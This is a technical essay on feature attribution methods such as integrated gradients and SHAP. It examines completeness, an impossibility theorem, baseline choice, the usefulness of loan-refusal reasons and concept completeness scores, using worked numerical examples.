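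Sceptics argue that completeness does little to show how a model's output would respond if the input changed, because a complete attribution divides up the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

### Scores that point the wrong way

Even for a linear model, the sign of an attribution does not show whether increasing the input would raise or lower the output. Suppose an approval score rises by 2 points for every 10,000 dollars of income. If an applicant earns 30,000 dollars and the baseline income is 50,000, income gets an attribution of −4. This correctly reflects that the applicant's income lowers the score by 4 points relative to the baseline, but earning more would still raise the score. An applicant who earns exactly 50,000 dollars gets an attribution of 0 for income, although another 10,000 would add 2 points.

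*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes an input's contribution to the output from the effect of changing that input. In its example, a model predicts someone's capital in ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums placed in two investments. If $x_1$ is 100,000 dollars and $x_2$ is 1,000, they contribute 105,000 and 10,000 dollars to the total, measured from zero. The first investment accounts for most of the capital, but an extra dollar in the second adds 10 dollars, compared with 1.05 in the first. Ancona and colleagues call the contributions to the total global attributions and the effects of small changes local attributions.

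Zeros are just as easy to misread. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects models in which SHAP gives 0 to a feature that matters to the prediction. One of them is a regression model with limited steepness, so sudden jumps in the output aren't to blame. A small model with two yes-or-no features shows how this can happen:

| | Feature 2 = 0 | Feature 2 = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
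| Feature 1 = 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Feature 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose all four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 0.5, and we explain the input $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1. SHAP distributes the difference of 0.5 between the two features. If feature 1 is added first, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. If it is added after feature 2, the expected output falls from 1.5 to 1. The two changes cancel, so feature 1 gets 0 and feature 2 gets the whole 0.5. Yet flipping feature 1 at this input doubles the output from 1 to 2, while flipping feature 2 changes nothing.

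### A theorem about guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that even a more careful reader can't, in general, extract the right answer from the scores. The paper treats the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. An analyst sees the scores for one input $x$ and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model near $x$, for instance that the output rises with a certain feature or that it doesn't.

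The analyst may use any rule, however clever. Let $h(\phi)$ be the probability of answering "rises" after seeing the scores $\phi$. As with a medical test, two numbers measure the quality of the rule. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "rises" when the output does rise, and specificity is the probability of answering "doesn't rise" when it doesn't. (This statistical term has nothing to do with the sensitivity axiom.) The analyst doesn't know the model's behavior in advance, so both numbers take their worst value over all the models that fit the hypothesis:

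$$\mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \text{ rises}} h(\phi(f, x)), \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \text{ does not rise}} \big[1 - h(\phi(f, x))\big].$$

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, and someone who always answers "rises" gets 1 and 0. In both cases the sum is 1, so a rule has to exceed 1 to be worth following. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the attribution method is complete and linear, every rule satisfies

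$$\mathrm{Sens}(h) + \mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1.$$

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

The proof is easiest to follow with a single feature. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the baseline. That average depends on the model's outputs far from $x$, but the hypotheses concern only its behavior near $x$. Changing the model far from $x$ can therefore change the attribution without changing which hypothesis is true.

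Suppose the input is $x = 2$ and the baseline is 0 or 4 with equal probability. The question is whether the output rises as $x$ increases from 1 to 3. All five models in the table output 2 at $x = 2$.

| Behavior between 1 and 3 | Output at 0 | Output at 4 | Baseline average | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Rises | 0 | 10 | 5 | −3 |
| Rises | 0 | −6 | −3 | 5 |
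| Stays flat | 2 | −8 | −3 | 5 |
| Falls | 4 | −10 | −3 | 5 |

The three rising models can have identical outputs between 1 and 3, but their attributions are 0, −3 and 5. The last three models behave differently there but all have an attribution of 5, so an analyst who sees only the attribution must treat them alike. If the analyst answers "rises" with probability $p$ when the attribution is 5, the sensitivity is at most $p$ because of the rising model and the specificity is at most $1 - p$ because of the falling one, so their sum is at most 1.

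The table also shows why the theorem needs its two assumptions. First, part of the baseline must lie outside the neighborhood in question, since otherwise there would be no distant outputs to adjust. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, and every model in the table can be built from at most five straight pieces.

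With many features, the full list of scores does not determine a model's local behavior any more than a single score does. Bilodeau and colleagues show this with models of the form $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, which add up a separate function of each feature. By linearity, the score of feature $j$ is $f_j(x_j)$ minus the baseline average of $f_j$, as in the one-feature case. They can therefore choose the functions so that every score stays the same while the model's local behavior reverses.

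Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, but the theorem shows that its scores don't justify inferences about the model's behavior. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem loosely when they summarize it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem is also separate from Caraker and colleagues' result on feature rankings, which depends on correlated features.

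### From constructed models to trained networks

The models in the table are artificial, and a defender could ask whether anything similar happens in practice.

Even a simple model such as $x^2 - x$, with a baseline of 0, can fail this way. Its output is negative for every $x$ between 0 and 1, so the attribution is negative too. But the slope, $2x - 1$, is positive once $x$ passes 0.5. At $x = 0.8$ the attribution is −0.16, yet a small increase in $x$ raises the output. The gradient isn't a complete attribution, but it gives the correct direction for small steps here.

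Even for a parabola, treating the sign of the attribution as the direction the output moves when the input increases can be wrong for half of the inputs between 0 and 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks to test attributions on two practical tasks. One was recourse, which means finding a change to the input that would improve the outcome, as a refused applicant would want. The other was detecting spurious features, which means finding out whether the model responds to a feature it should ignore. On tabular data, simpler methods that examine only the area around the input sometimes beat integrated gradients and SHAP. On images, every method performed close to chance.

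The tabular results fit the theorem, because the local methods don't depend on a distant baseline. The image results are worse for attribution in general, but they don't show that completeness is the cause, since the methods without it also failed.

### Removing features instead of nudging them

A defender might accept that attributions don't predict small changes and still expect them to predict removals. After all, a complete attribution correctly predicts what happens when every feature returns to its baseline. Ancona and colleagues asked in 2017 how far this extends to smaller groups. They say that an attribution satisfies Sensitivity-$n$ if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features,

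$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{S \to 0}),$$

where $x_{S \to 0}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to a baseline of zero. When $n$ equals the total number of features, this is additive completeness. When $n = 1$, each score must equal the drop in output from removing that feature alone. Occlusion, a method that removes one feature at a time and records the drop, satisfies this case by construction.

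For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, no single list of scores can satisfy both Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2. Removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so Sensitivity-1 requires scores of 1 and 1. Removing both also lowers it by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires scores that sum to 1. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each feature one half, which is complete, but each score is half the effect of removing that feature. Similarly, returning only the applicant's credit history to its reference value might not change the applicant's score by the 1.1 points attributed to credit history.

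Ancona and colleagues conclude that the methods they study satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ only if the model is linear, at least on the data in question. This condition is too strict for some of the methods. The proof assumes that every nonlinear model has two features whose joint removal has a different effect from the sum of their separate removals, but $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has no such pair. On that function, integrated gradients and occlusion both give the scores $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, and the scores of any removed features add up to the resulting change in output. For these two methods, only interaction between features rules out a perfect match.

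When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, complete and linear attributions predict the effect of every removal exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues use the same kind of function to show that the scores do not reliably predict the effects of small changes. An analyst may therefore be able to trust a score as the effect of deleting a word but still be wrong to use it to predict the effect of slightly altering a number.

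Ancona and colleagues measured how well the sum of a feature set's scores correlates with the change in output when those features are removed. They drew 100 random sets of each size, up to about 80% of the input, and averaged the correlation over a thousand samples from each dataset. Occlusion did best for small sets but got steadily worse as the sets grew, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did better on large sets. On a digit classifier, for example, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those that integrated gradients ranked highest had the larger effect.

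The results also depended on the type of network. For a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed and their correlations were close to the maximum for almost every set size, because each word contributed nearly independently of its context. For Inception V3, a much deeper image network, the gradient-based methods were often wrong even about the sign of a contribution.

### Reasons that applicants can't use

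Misreading an attribution does the most obvious harm in recourse. US lenders commonly use SHAP or LIME to choose the reasons they list in refusal notices. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested whether applicants could act on reasons chosen this way.

They define the responsiveness score of a feature as the probability that a randomly chosen feasible change to that feature would lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the application with two loans or none but refuse it with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would lead to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. Changing one feature can also change others. If someone's account history gets two years longer, their age must rise as well.

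Cheon and colleagues trained several kinds of model on three lending datasets and built notices from the four highest-scoring features. For a logistic regression on the HELOC dataset, 41.0% of refused applicants could have won approval by changing one feature, 36.8% would have had to change two or more, and 22.2% couldn't have won approval at all. Because no list of single features could have helped the last two groups, the table shows how often SHAP helped the first, calculated from the shares that Cheon and colleagues report.

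| Data | Model | Refused applicants whom one change could help | SHAP notice names a feature that works for them | Same, without features nobody can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELOC | Logistic regression | 41.0% | 55% | 72% |
| HELOC | XGBoost | 25.3% | 70% | 81% |
| German credit | Logistic regression | 74.2% | 0% | 47% |
| German credit | XGBoost | 68.2% | 1% | 48% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 72.4% | 73% | 92% |
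| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 76.0% | 75% | 91% |

On the German data, the SHAP notices were almost useless for this purpose, mainly because only 9 of the 36 features can change. Dropping the features that cannot change helped a great deal, but about half of these applicants still had no usable reason.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues can't explain the failures in the logistic regression rows, because it relies on nonlinear models and a logistic regression's score is linear in the features. Applicants couldn't change some of the highlighted features at all, and couldn't change others enough to reach the approval threshold. To avoid this, an attribution method would need information about which changes people can make, and better arithmetic can't supply that.

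Even a notice that lists a responsive feature can mislead if it doesn't specify the change needed. In a version of the Give Me Some Credit data with continuous features, one applicant was using 99% of the available credit. Reducing this to 66% or 50% would have brought approval, but reducing it to 55% would not. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100 dollars, could get the loan through a change in income only by earning at least 581 dollars less. A lender could discover these faults in the XGBoost model by querying it, but a list of SHAP scores would not show them.

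### What defenders answer

One reply is that the theorem describes the worst case. It rules out a guarantee over every model in a rich class, but a bank has one model, trained on real data, and its outputs may be much better behaved. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, interpret the theorem this way and attribute the failure to assumptions that are too general. They also prove a result in the opposite direction. For a smooth model, any attribution that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom has the form

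$$\phi_j = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)\,(x_j - x_j') + r_j.$$

If the features lie between 0 and 1 and changing the model has a limited effect on the attribution, the vector of remainders $r$ has a length of at most $L_x d M / 2$, where $L_x$ measures the strength of that effect, $d$ is the number of features and $M$ is the model's largest curvature. A linear model has $M = 0$, so each score is exactly the slope times the feature's distance from the baseline. Dividing the score by that distance gives the slope, unless the distance is zero.

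So a complete attribution can show what happens when an input changes if the model is linear and the reader knows the baseline, and can show it approximately if the model is nearly linear. Weak interaction between features isn't enough. The counterexamples of Bilodeau and colleagues have no interactions at all, and they fail because the functions of individual features are curved. The bound gives little assurance for large networks, since it grows with the number of features. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the analysis to ReLU networks by smoothing out the kinks, but the curvature at a kink grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks.

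Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the axioms too restrictive and keep only linearity, dropping completeness. In the simplest version of their alternative, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary over their whole range.

Another reply is that the sceptics test whether attributions show what happens when an input changes, which attributions were never meant to show. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on 2,000 simulated cases in which the outcome was $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise. The gradient with respect to $X_1$ was close to 1 whatever the value of $X_1$. This correctly measures sensitivity to $X_1$, but not how much $X_1$ contributed to a particular outcome. Koenen and Wright therefore argue that gradients are unsuitable as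 the ground truth for evaluating methods that divide the output among the inputs.

This seems right, and it justifies completeness for its original purpose. An insurance customer who asks what the extra 300 dollars are for wants the bill divided, and a list of slopes wouldn't do that. But it also means accepting the sceptics' main point, since a customer who asks how to lower the premium needs something else. Sarpong and Commey make a similar distinction between attributions and causal effects, and consider confusing them a major source of error in high-stakes settings.

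Attributions can also reveal inputs whose effect single changes miss. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ acts like an OR gate, so resetting either input alone leaves the output at 1. One-at-a-time tests of circuits miss OR gates for the same reason. The Shapley values must add up to the total change in output, which is 1, and each input gets one half. This can help find spurious features. If a model recognizes a hospital from either of two marks on an X-ray, removing one mark at a time would not change its prediction, so both marks would look harmless.

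Some researchers accept the theorem and give up the axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) presents an attribution method for large models in which token scores don't have to sum to the class prediction, and cites the theorem as a main motivation. In *Matryoshka Attribution* (2026), Arora, Acharya and colleagues learn an ordering of a language model's internal components. At each training step, they keep a random number of the top-ranked components, mostly replace the activations of the rest with those from a different input, and adjust the ordering to preserve the original behavior. They argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their method because adding a constant to every score leaves the ordering unchanged, so the scores don't have to sum to any particular value.

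That argument shows only that the proof doesn't cover the method. Giving up completeness doesn't by itself make scores informative about local changes. Occlusion isn't complete in general, but for a model with one feature it gives the same number as a complete attribution with the same baseline, so it would also fail on the models in the table above. The problem comes from comparing the input with a distant point. Arora and colleagues' better argument is that their method optimizes a loss function the user chooses for the task. Bilodeau and colleagues had called for methods of this kind.

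### Asking the model directly

The sceptics propose defining the task and then querying the model. To find out whether more income would help an applicant, an analyst can raise the income in the input and rerun the model. To find out whether a network depends on a watermark, the analyst can alter the watermark in many images and count how often the prediction changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough evaluations near the input give reliable answers about local behavior, which complete and linear attributions can't guarantee.

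Responsiveness scores are an example of this approach. When a feature has only a few possible values, Cheon and colleagues try them all. For continuous features, they draw 500 feasible changes at random. If none of the 500 leads to approval, the true probability of success is very likely below 1%, because a feature that worked 1% of the time would fail all 500 times with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. A lender can use such results to identify applicants who can't get approved by changing any single feature, instead of sending them four reasons that won't help them get approved.

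Direct queries don't need a baseline, but the analyst still has to decide which changes to try and how likely each one is. Cheon and colleagues treat all feasible changes as equally likely and impose only constraints that hold for everyone. Their scores are therefore upper limits, because a change that meets those constraints may still be impossible for a particular applicant. The result also describes only how the model responds to a changed input. Raising the income in the input may bring approval, but a person who changes jobs to earn more may also shorten their employment history, which could lead the model to reject them.

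The other drawback is that the test needs many model runs. At 500 runs per feature, testing ten features of a credit model takes 5,000 runs for each applicant, while exact Shapley values against a single baseline need 1,024. Either is quick for a credit model, but at the same rate, testing every pixel in a 224-by-224 image would take about 25 million runs, even counting each pixel as one feature.

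Testing each feature separately can't help the 36.8% of refused HELOC applicants who would have to change at least two features together. Arora and colleagues note that a complete causal account of $n$ components requires interventions on every subset, or $2^n$ runs. For the 43 features in the HELOC data, that would be about 8.8 trillion runs per applicant, even if each feature had only one alternative value.

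## How far the choice of baseline decides the answer

A complete attribution needs a baseline, although direct queries don't. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove this with a model that always outputs the same nonzero number $c$. The output depends on no feature, so the dummy axiom gives every feature a score of zero, and the scores can't sum to $c$. Subtracting the output at a baseline $x'$ removes the contradiction, because the scores then have to sum to $f(x) - f(x') = c - c = 0$. Relevance propagation can divide up $f(x)$ itself only because it assigns the constant to a bias, which is not a feature.

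A feature with no influence near the input may still need a nonzero score. Suppose a model outputs 1 for incomes of at least 30,000 dollars and 0 otherwise, the baseline income is 20,000 dollars, and the applicant earns 80,000. Small changes in the applicant's income don't affect the output, so a rule that gives zero to every locally irrelevant feature would give every feature zero. But completeness requires the scores to sum to 1, the difference between the outputs at 80,000 and 20,000. With a baseline of 30,000 or more, they would have to sum to 0.

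### One applicant, three reasons

Suppose a bank scores the risk of default as $0.4m + 0.05d$, where $m$ is the number of missed payments and $d$ is debt as a percentage of income. An applicant with three missed payments and debt equal to 40% of income scores 3.2. The bank could compare this applicant with a typical approved customer, the average applicant or a typical refused applicant.

| Baseline | Missed payments | Debt | Baseline score | Credit to missed payments | Credit to debt | Total |
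| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved customer | 0 | 30% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Average applicant | 2 | 30% | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Refused applicant | 4 | 30% | 3.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

All three attributions are complete. With the approved customer as the baseline, missed payments are the main reason for the high score, but with the average applicant as the baseline, the main reason is debt. With the refused applicant as the baseline, missed payments count in favor of the applicant being scored.

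Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores for a linear model, so the choice of attribution method can't explain these differences. A bank that sends only the top reason could change that reason from missed payments to debt by changing the baseline.

Attributions can also change sign with the baseline in trained networks. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching from an all-zero baseline to an average one reversed the sign of most features' integrated gradients attributions, for the same model and input.

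### Why black pixels get no credit

Integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$, so with a black baseline image every black pixel gets a score of zero, however much the network relies on it. Shapley values with a fixed baseline also give zero to any feature that already has its baseline value, because switching it on doesn't change the model's output.

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, show how the baseline affects attributions for a photograph of black jets. Integrated gradients with a black baseline marked the jets as unimportant, although they were the objects the network had to classify. Because the scores must add up to the change in output, the other pixels received all the attribution. A white baseline would fix this for the jets but cause the same problem for white objects.

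Some methods have a baseline that the user never chose. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that gradient times input compares the input with an all-zero state. Their test case is the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe simplified convection and behave chaotically. Its all-zero state is an unstable equilibrium that the system never visits in the long run. But if a researcher first subtracts the mean from each variable, as is common before training a network, zero stands for the average state, and the scores are then relative to that state instead.

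### How much the baseline changes measured performance

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, measured the effect using ResNet18 on 500 ImageNet images. Their test adds pixels in order of attribution and tracks the network's confidence, then does the same while removing pixels. The score is the difference between the two results, and higher is better.

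The three methods tested all satisfy completeness. Guided integrated gradients replaces the straight line from baseline to image with a path that first changes the pixels with the smallest slopes. The paper's own spectral method breaks the difference between baseline and image into simple patterns and adds the strongest ones first.

| Baseline | Integrated gradients | Guided integrated gradients | Spectral integrated gradients |
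| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black image | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Average color | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy of the image | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

Replacing the black baseline image with a blurred one nearly doubled the score of integrated gradients and reduced the spectral method's lead over it from a factor of 2.2 to about 3%. With the average color as the baseline, guided integrated gradients came first. Kim and colleagues emphasize that their method varies least across baselines, which is an advantage for users who don't know which baseline to pick. But their main comparison uses the black image for all three methods, so much of the improvement it shows over integrated gradients may come from a baseline that suits integrated gradients badly.

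### The tests have baselines too

A test that removes pixels must replace them with something, and that replacement is a second baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 15 attribution methods with the deletion test, which replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and rates a method better the faster the output drops. On a ResNet50, the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement used, such as black, noise or a local average.

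Even for a linear model, the way a test perturbs features affects which attribution methods it favors. Setting feature $i$ to zero removes $w_ix_i$ from the output, so this test favors methods that score features by weight times value, including integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Adding random noise to the feature changes the output by $w_i$ times the noise, whatever the value of $x_i$, so this test favors methods that score features by slope. Suppose two features have weights 3 and 1 and values 1 and 10. Setting them to zero removes 3 and 10, so the second feature matters more. Adding the same noise to each changes the output three times as much for the first feature, so the first matters more.

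The insertion test works in reverse, starting from an image made only of the baseline and adding the highest-scoring pixels first. Its rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues think this is for a bad reason. About 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything the network had seen in training, so methods scored well mostly by quickly making the image look normal.

Their results also cast doubt on the idea that a baseline stands for "nothing present". The network still confidently predicted a class for most of the baselines when shown images made entirely of them. None of the existing baselines they tested removed the information in an image while keeping the image close to the training data. Filling the gaps with realistic content doesn't solve this, because if a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, a program that fills in the missing background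 will add more snow. Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that makes the input to the network's last layer zero. This gave a better compromise between removing information and staying close to the training data, but the image differs for every network.

A method can also score better because it shares a baseline with the test. In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) compared their method with ten others on insertion and deletion tests that replace pixels with blurred ones. Of those ten, the best on both tests was a version of integrated gradients that moves from a blurred image to the sharp one. They suggest that the match between its path and the test may partly explain its lead. Insertion and deletion scores therefore can't settle which baseline is right, because the tests themselves require choosing one.

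### What the remedies assume

Sarpong and Commey describe one remedy, expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data. The scores then sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output over those baselines. Black pixels can get credit, because most training images aren't black in the same places.

This assumes that the training data are the right comparison group and that the average of several answers is useful. If the bank gave equal weight to the approved and the refused customer in the table above, missed payments would get $(1.2 - 0.4)/2 = 0.4$, the same as in the comparison with the average applicant. The average does not show that missed payments count strongly against the applicant in one comparison and for the applicant in the other. A well-chosen group can still be better than a single arbitrary point. Martino and Tschiatschek cite work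 in particle physics in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline.

Another remedy is to use a baseline for which the network does not favor any class. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a neutral baseline must lie on the decision boundary, where a two-class network gives each class a probability of one half. They add that it should be the boundary point closest to the input and lie within the range of the training data. Their algorithm starts from an input and repeatedly steps toward a random training example of the class to which the network currently gives the lower probability. The steps shrink as the probability approaches one half. Users can run the search many times and pick the point closest to the input.

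Choosing the closest point keeps the path from crossing the boundary again, and Morasso and colleagues say it makes the attributions positive. In a linear model, the shortest path to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight $w_i$, so multiplying that change by the weight gives an attribution proportional to $w_i^2$. But the sign then no longer shows which features count for or against the prediction. Morasso and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the average slope and the difference from the baseline separately.

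The closest point also depends on the units. Suppose the bank refuses scores above 2.4, so the applicant is 0.8 over the limit. With debt in percentage points, the weights are 0.4 for missed payments and 0.05 for debt, and their shares are 0.79 and 0.01. With debt in tens of percentage points, the weights are 0.4 and 0.5, and the shares are 0.31 and 0.49. The main reason for the refusal changes from missed payments to debt, even though the model and the applicant are the same. Integrated gradients doesn't depend on units once the baseline is fixed, but using the closest point as the baseline makes the result depend on them. Morasso and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data with two classes, including simulated brain images.

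Salek and Enguehard keep the baseline and change the path. They look for the shortest path, measuring length by how much the model's output changes along it, with rises and falls both adding to the total. Such a path avoids detours through regions where the output changes quickly. It can also give credit to the black jets. A straight line from a black image keeps a black pixel black, but a curved path can brighten the pixel and darken it again. If the output's slope with respect to the pixel differs between brightening and darkening, the pixel gets a nonzero score. However, such a path is not monotone, so it loses the guarantee that a pixel's score can't be negative when brightening the pixel never lowers the output.

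They justify the method with a new axiom, which requires the absolute values of the scores to sum to the absolute change in output. This would prevent a large positive score and a large negative one from canceling. They state that a path method satisfies the axiom exactly when it uses the shortest path, but that can't be true in general, as the bank's model shows. Its slopes are constant, so every path from the refused applicant gives scores of −0.4 and 0.5. Their absolute values sum to 0.9, while the output changes by only 0.1. The cancellation is also correct here, since the applicant has fewer missed payments than the baseline but more debt.

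On photographs, a method that uses a different path did better than integrated gradients in tests that mask the highest-scoring pixels. However, the attributions add up to the same total along every path between the same two endpoints, so a new path can't make a black image a more sensible baseline.

Martino and Tschiatschek choose a reference prediction, one that gives every class the same probability, instead of a baseline input. Starting from the image, their algorithm changes the pixels in small steps to move the prediction toward this reference and integrates the gradients along the way. It may stop before reaching the reference, so the attributions sum to the difference between the network's outputs at the image and at the endpoint. The method assumes that equal probabilities mean "no information", and users need to know what the endpoint looks like to interpret the sum. A user could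 also choose a tie between two classes as the reference, to find out why the network preferred one to the other.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

For Shapley values, the user also has to decide what replaces an absent feature in the model's input. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two options besides a fixed baseline value. The conditional option, which defines SHAP, averages over the values that are likely given the features that are present. The interventional option, a common shortcut for SHAP, fills in values from a reference distribution regardless of those features.

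Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but in the data the two features are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the input $(1, 1)$ the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the scores must sum to 0.5. The interventional option gives 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. The conditional option gives each feature 0.25, because knowing $x_2$ is as informative as knowing $x_1$. The interventional scores are better for debugging the model, because $x_2$ has no effect on the output. The conditional scores describe how informative each feature is about the prediction.

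Researchers disagree about which option should be the default. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional option for almost all uses, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional option in risk management, because the interventional one runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. Such combinations can also help someone deceive an auditor. Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate on real data but not on the artificial combinations that LIME and SHAP use, so its explanations look harmless.

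### Is the dependence a flaw?

Defenders of baselines reply that attributions should depend on the baseline, because every "why" question involves a comparison and a different comparison calls for a different answer. Higgs and colleagues say that an explicit baseline can be an advantage because it makes the user's question clear. For a weather forecast, they suggest the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast or another forecast from the same set of simulations.

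In one experiment, a network learned to forecast the Lorenz-63 system a short time ahead almost perfectly. With the average state as the baseline, integrated gradients and SHAP gave similar results, and both found the variable $y$ most important. Plain slopes and methods with an implicit baseline gave signed attributions that were almost uncorrelated with each other (correlations between −0.08 and 0.02). Much of the disagreement therefore arose because the methods measured different things about the same network.

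This reply works for the bank, where every row of the table answers a question someone might ask. It works less well for a black image, since hardly anyone wants to know why a network's output for a jet differs from its output for a black rectangle. Higgs and colleagues raise a similar problem in their field, where the average state may never occur and the path toward it may pass through states with no physical meaning. Sarpong and Commey count baseline dependence as a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present one attribution as the only correct answer. That rule is reasonable, but it doesn't protect an applicant from a lender who states a baseline chosen to produce a convenient reason.

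### What to report with an attribution

Anyone who publishes an attribution should report the baseline and the outputs $f(x)$ and $f(x')$. For an average over data, this means naming the dataset and the number of samples. If an algorithm found the baseline, readers need to see that baseline and know the units in which distance was measured. If the inputs have been standardized, "zero" is not enough to describe the baseline.

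The scale of the output matters too. Kim and colleagues explained class probabilities by default. When they switched to raw class scores, their method did worse in all nine combinations of dataset and network, by an average of 0.129 on the same kind of test. A total of 0.9 also means something different for a probability than for a raw score. Anyone reporting Shapley values should state how the method represents absent features. For integrated gradients, they should name the path and give the remaining gap between the computed sum and the true difference.

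Percentages can mislead when the two outputs are almost equal. With the refused applicant as the baseline, debt accounts for 0.5 of a total difference of 0.1, or 500%. The bank could instead write that the applicant scored 3.2, compared with 1.5 for an approved customer with no missed payments and debts of 30%, and that missed payments account for 1.2 of the difference. It should also say that missed payments are not the main reason with other reasonable baselines.

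## Are sufficient concepts the ones the model uses?

The concept completeness score doesn't compare an input with a baseline, so a lender can't influence it by choosing a convenient one. But a high score doesn't show that the network uses the concepts. If "overstretched", "short credit record" and "recent missed payment" are together enough to recover nearly every decision a bank's network makes, they contain enough information about those decisions, but possibly for reasons unrelated to how the network makes them.

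### Three ways to score high

In an artificial example, one layer of a network holds two numbers for each applicant. $m$ is 1 if the applicant recently missed a payment and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is 1 if the applicant has a short credit record and 0 otherwise. The prediction head refuses the applicant if $m$ is above 0.5 and ignores $s$. Half of the applicants have missed a payment, half have a short record, and the two numbers agree for 95% of them. The completeness score treats the network's own decisions as the correct answers, as Feng and colleagues proposed. Guessing is right half the time.

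The concept "would be refused" gets a completeness score of 1 but explains nothing, because it is the decision under another name. Any classifier with a linear head contains concepts like this, because the inner product of the activations with a class's weight vector is that class's score, up to a constant. A network that sorts birds into 200 species therefore has a complete set of 200 concepts, such as "looks like a crow", before anyone has searched for one. These concepts even pass a test of whether the model uses them, since moving the activations far enough along a class's weight vector changes the prediction. But a useful concept is one that a person can check in the input without knowing the model's answer, and nobody can tell whether "looks like a crow", in this sense, applies to a photograph without running the network.

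Arbitrary directions also work if, as noted earlier, there are enough of them to span the layer. In the artificial network, the scores $m + s$ and $m - s$ mean nothing to a loan officer, but half their sum is $m$, so the pair is complete. More generally, let $W$ be the weights of a linear head that reads a layer with $d$ dimensions, and let $W_C$ hold at least $d$ random concept vectors. Such a matrix almost certainly has a left inverse $W_C^{+}$, so a new head with the weights $W_F = W W_C^{+}$ gives

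$$W_F W_C = W W_C^{+} W_C = W.$$

The new head takes only the random scores as input and makes exactly the original predictions. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* describes this as a known weakness of models that predict through a wide layer of concepts. Fewer vectors are enough if the activations vary along only a few directions. For example, four random vectors almost certainly recover activations that all lie in a four-dimensional subspace.

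The third problem is that a concept can score highly through correlation alone. "Short credit record" agrees with the network's decision for 95% of applicants, so its completeness score is $(0.95 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.9$, but the head does not use $s$. The network would still refuse an applicant who had missed a payment if their credit record were longer.

### What the learned map adds

The 0.9 comes from the map $g$, which turns concept scores back into activations. The head needs a value for $m$, so $g$ learns that applicants with a short record have usually missed a payment and fills it in. Keeping the model's own head doesn't prevent this, because a flexible $g$ can compute the answer itself and then give the head activations typical of that answer.

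Analysts can check for this in three ways. They can replace $g$ with a rule that only puts a concept's score back along that concept's own direction, so that it cannot fill in numbers from correlations. They can test $g$, without retraining it, on data in which the usual correlations no longer hold. They can also compute the completeness score for as many random directions as there are concepts. The table applies these checks to the artificial network, with $(0.6, 0.8)$ as the arbitrary direction. The last column uses new applicants, among whom a short record and a missed payment are unrelated.

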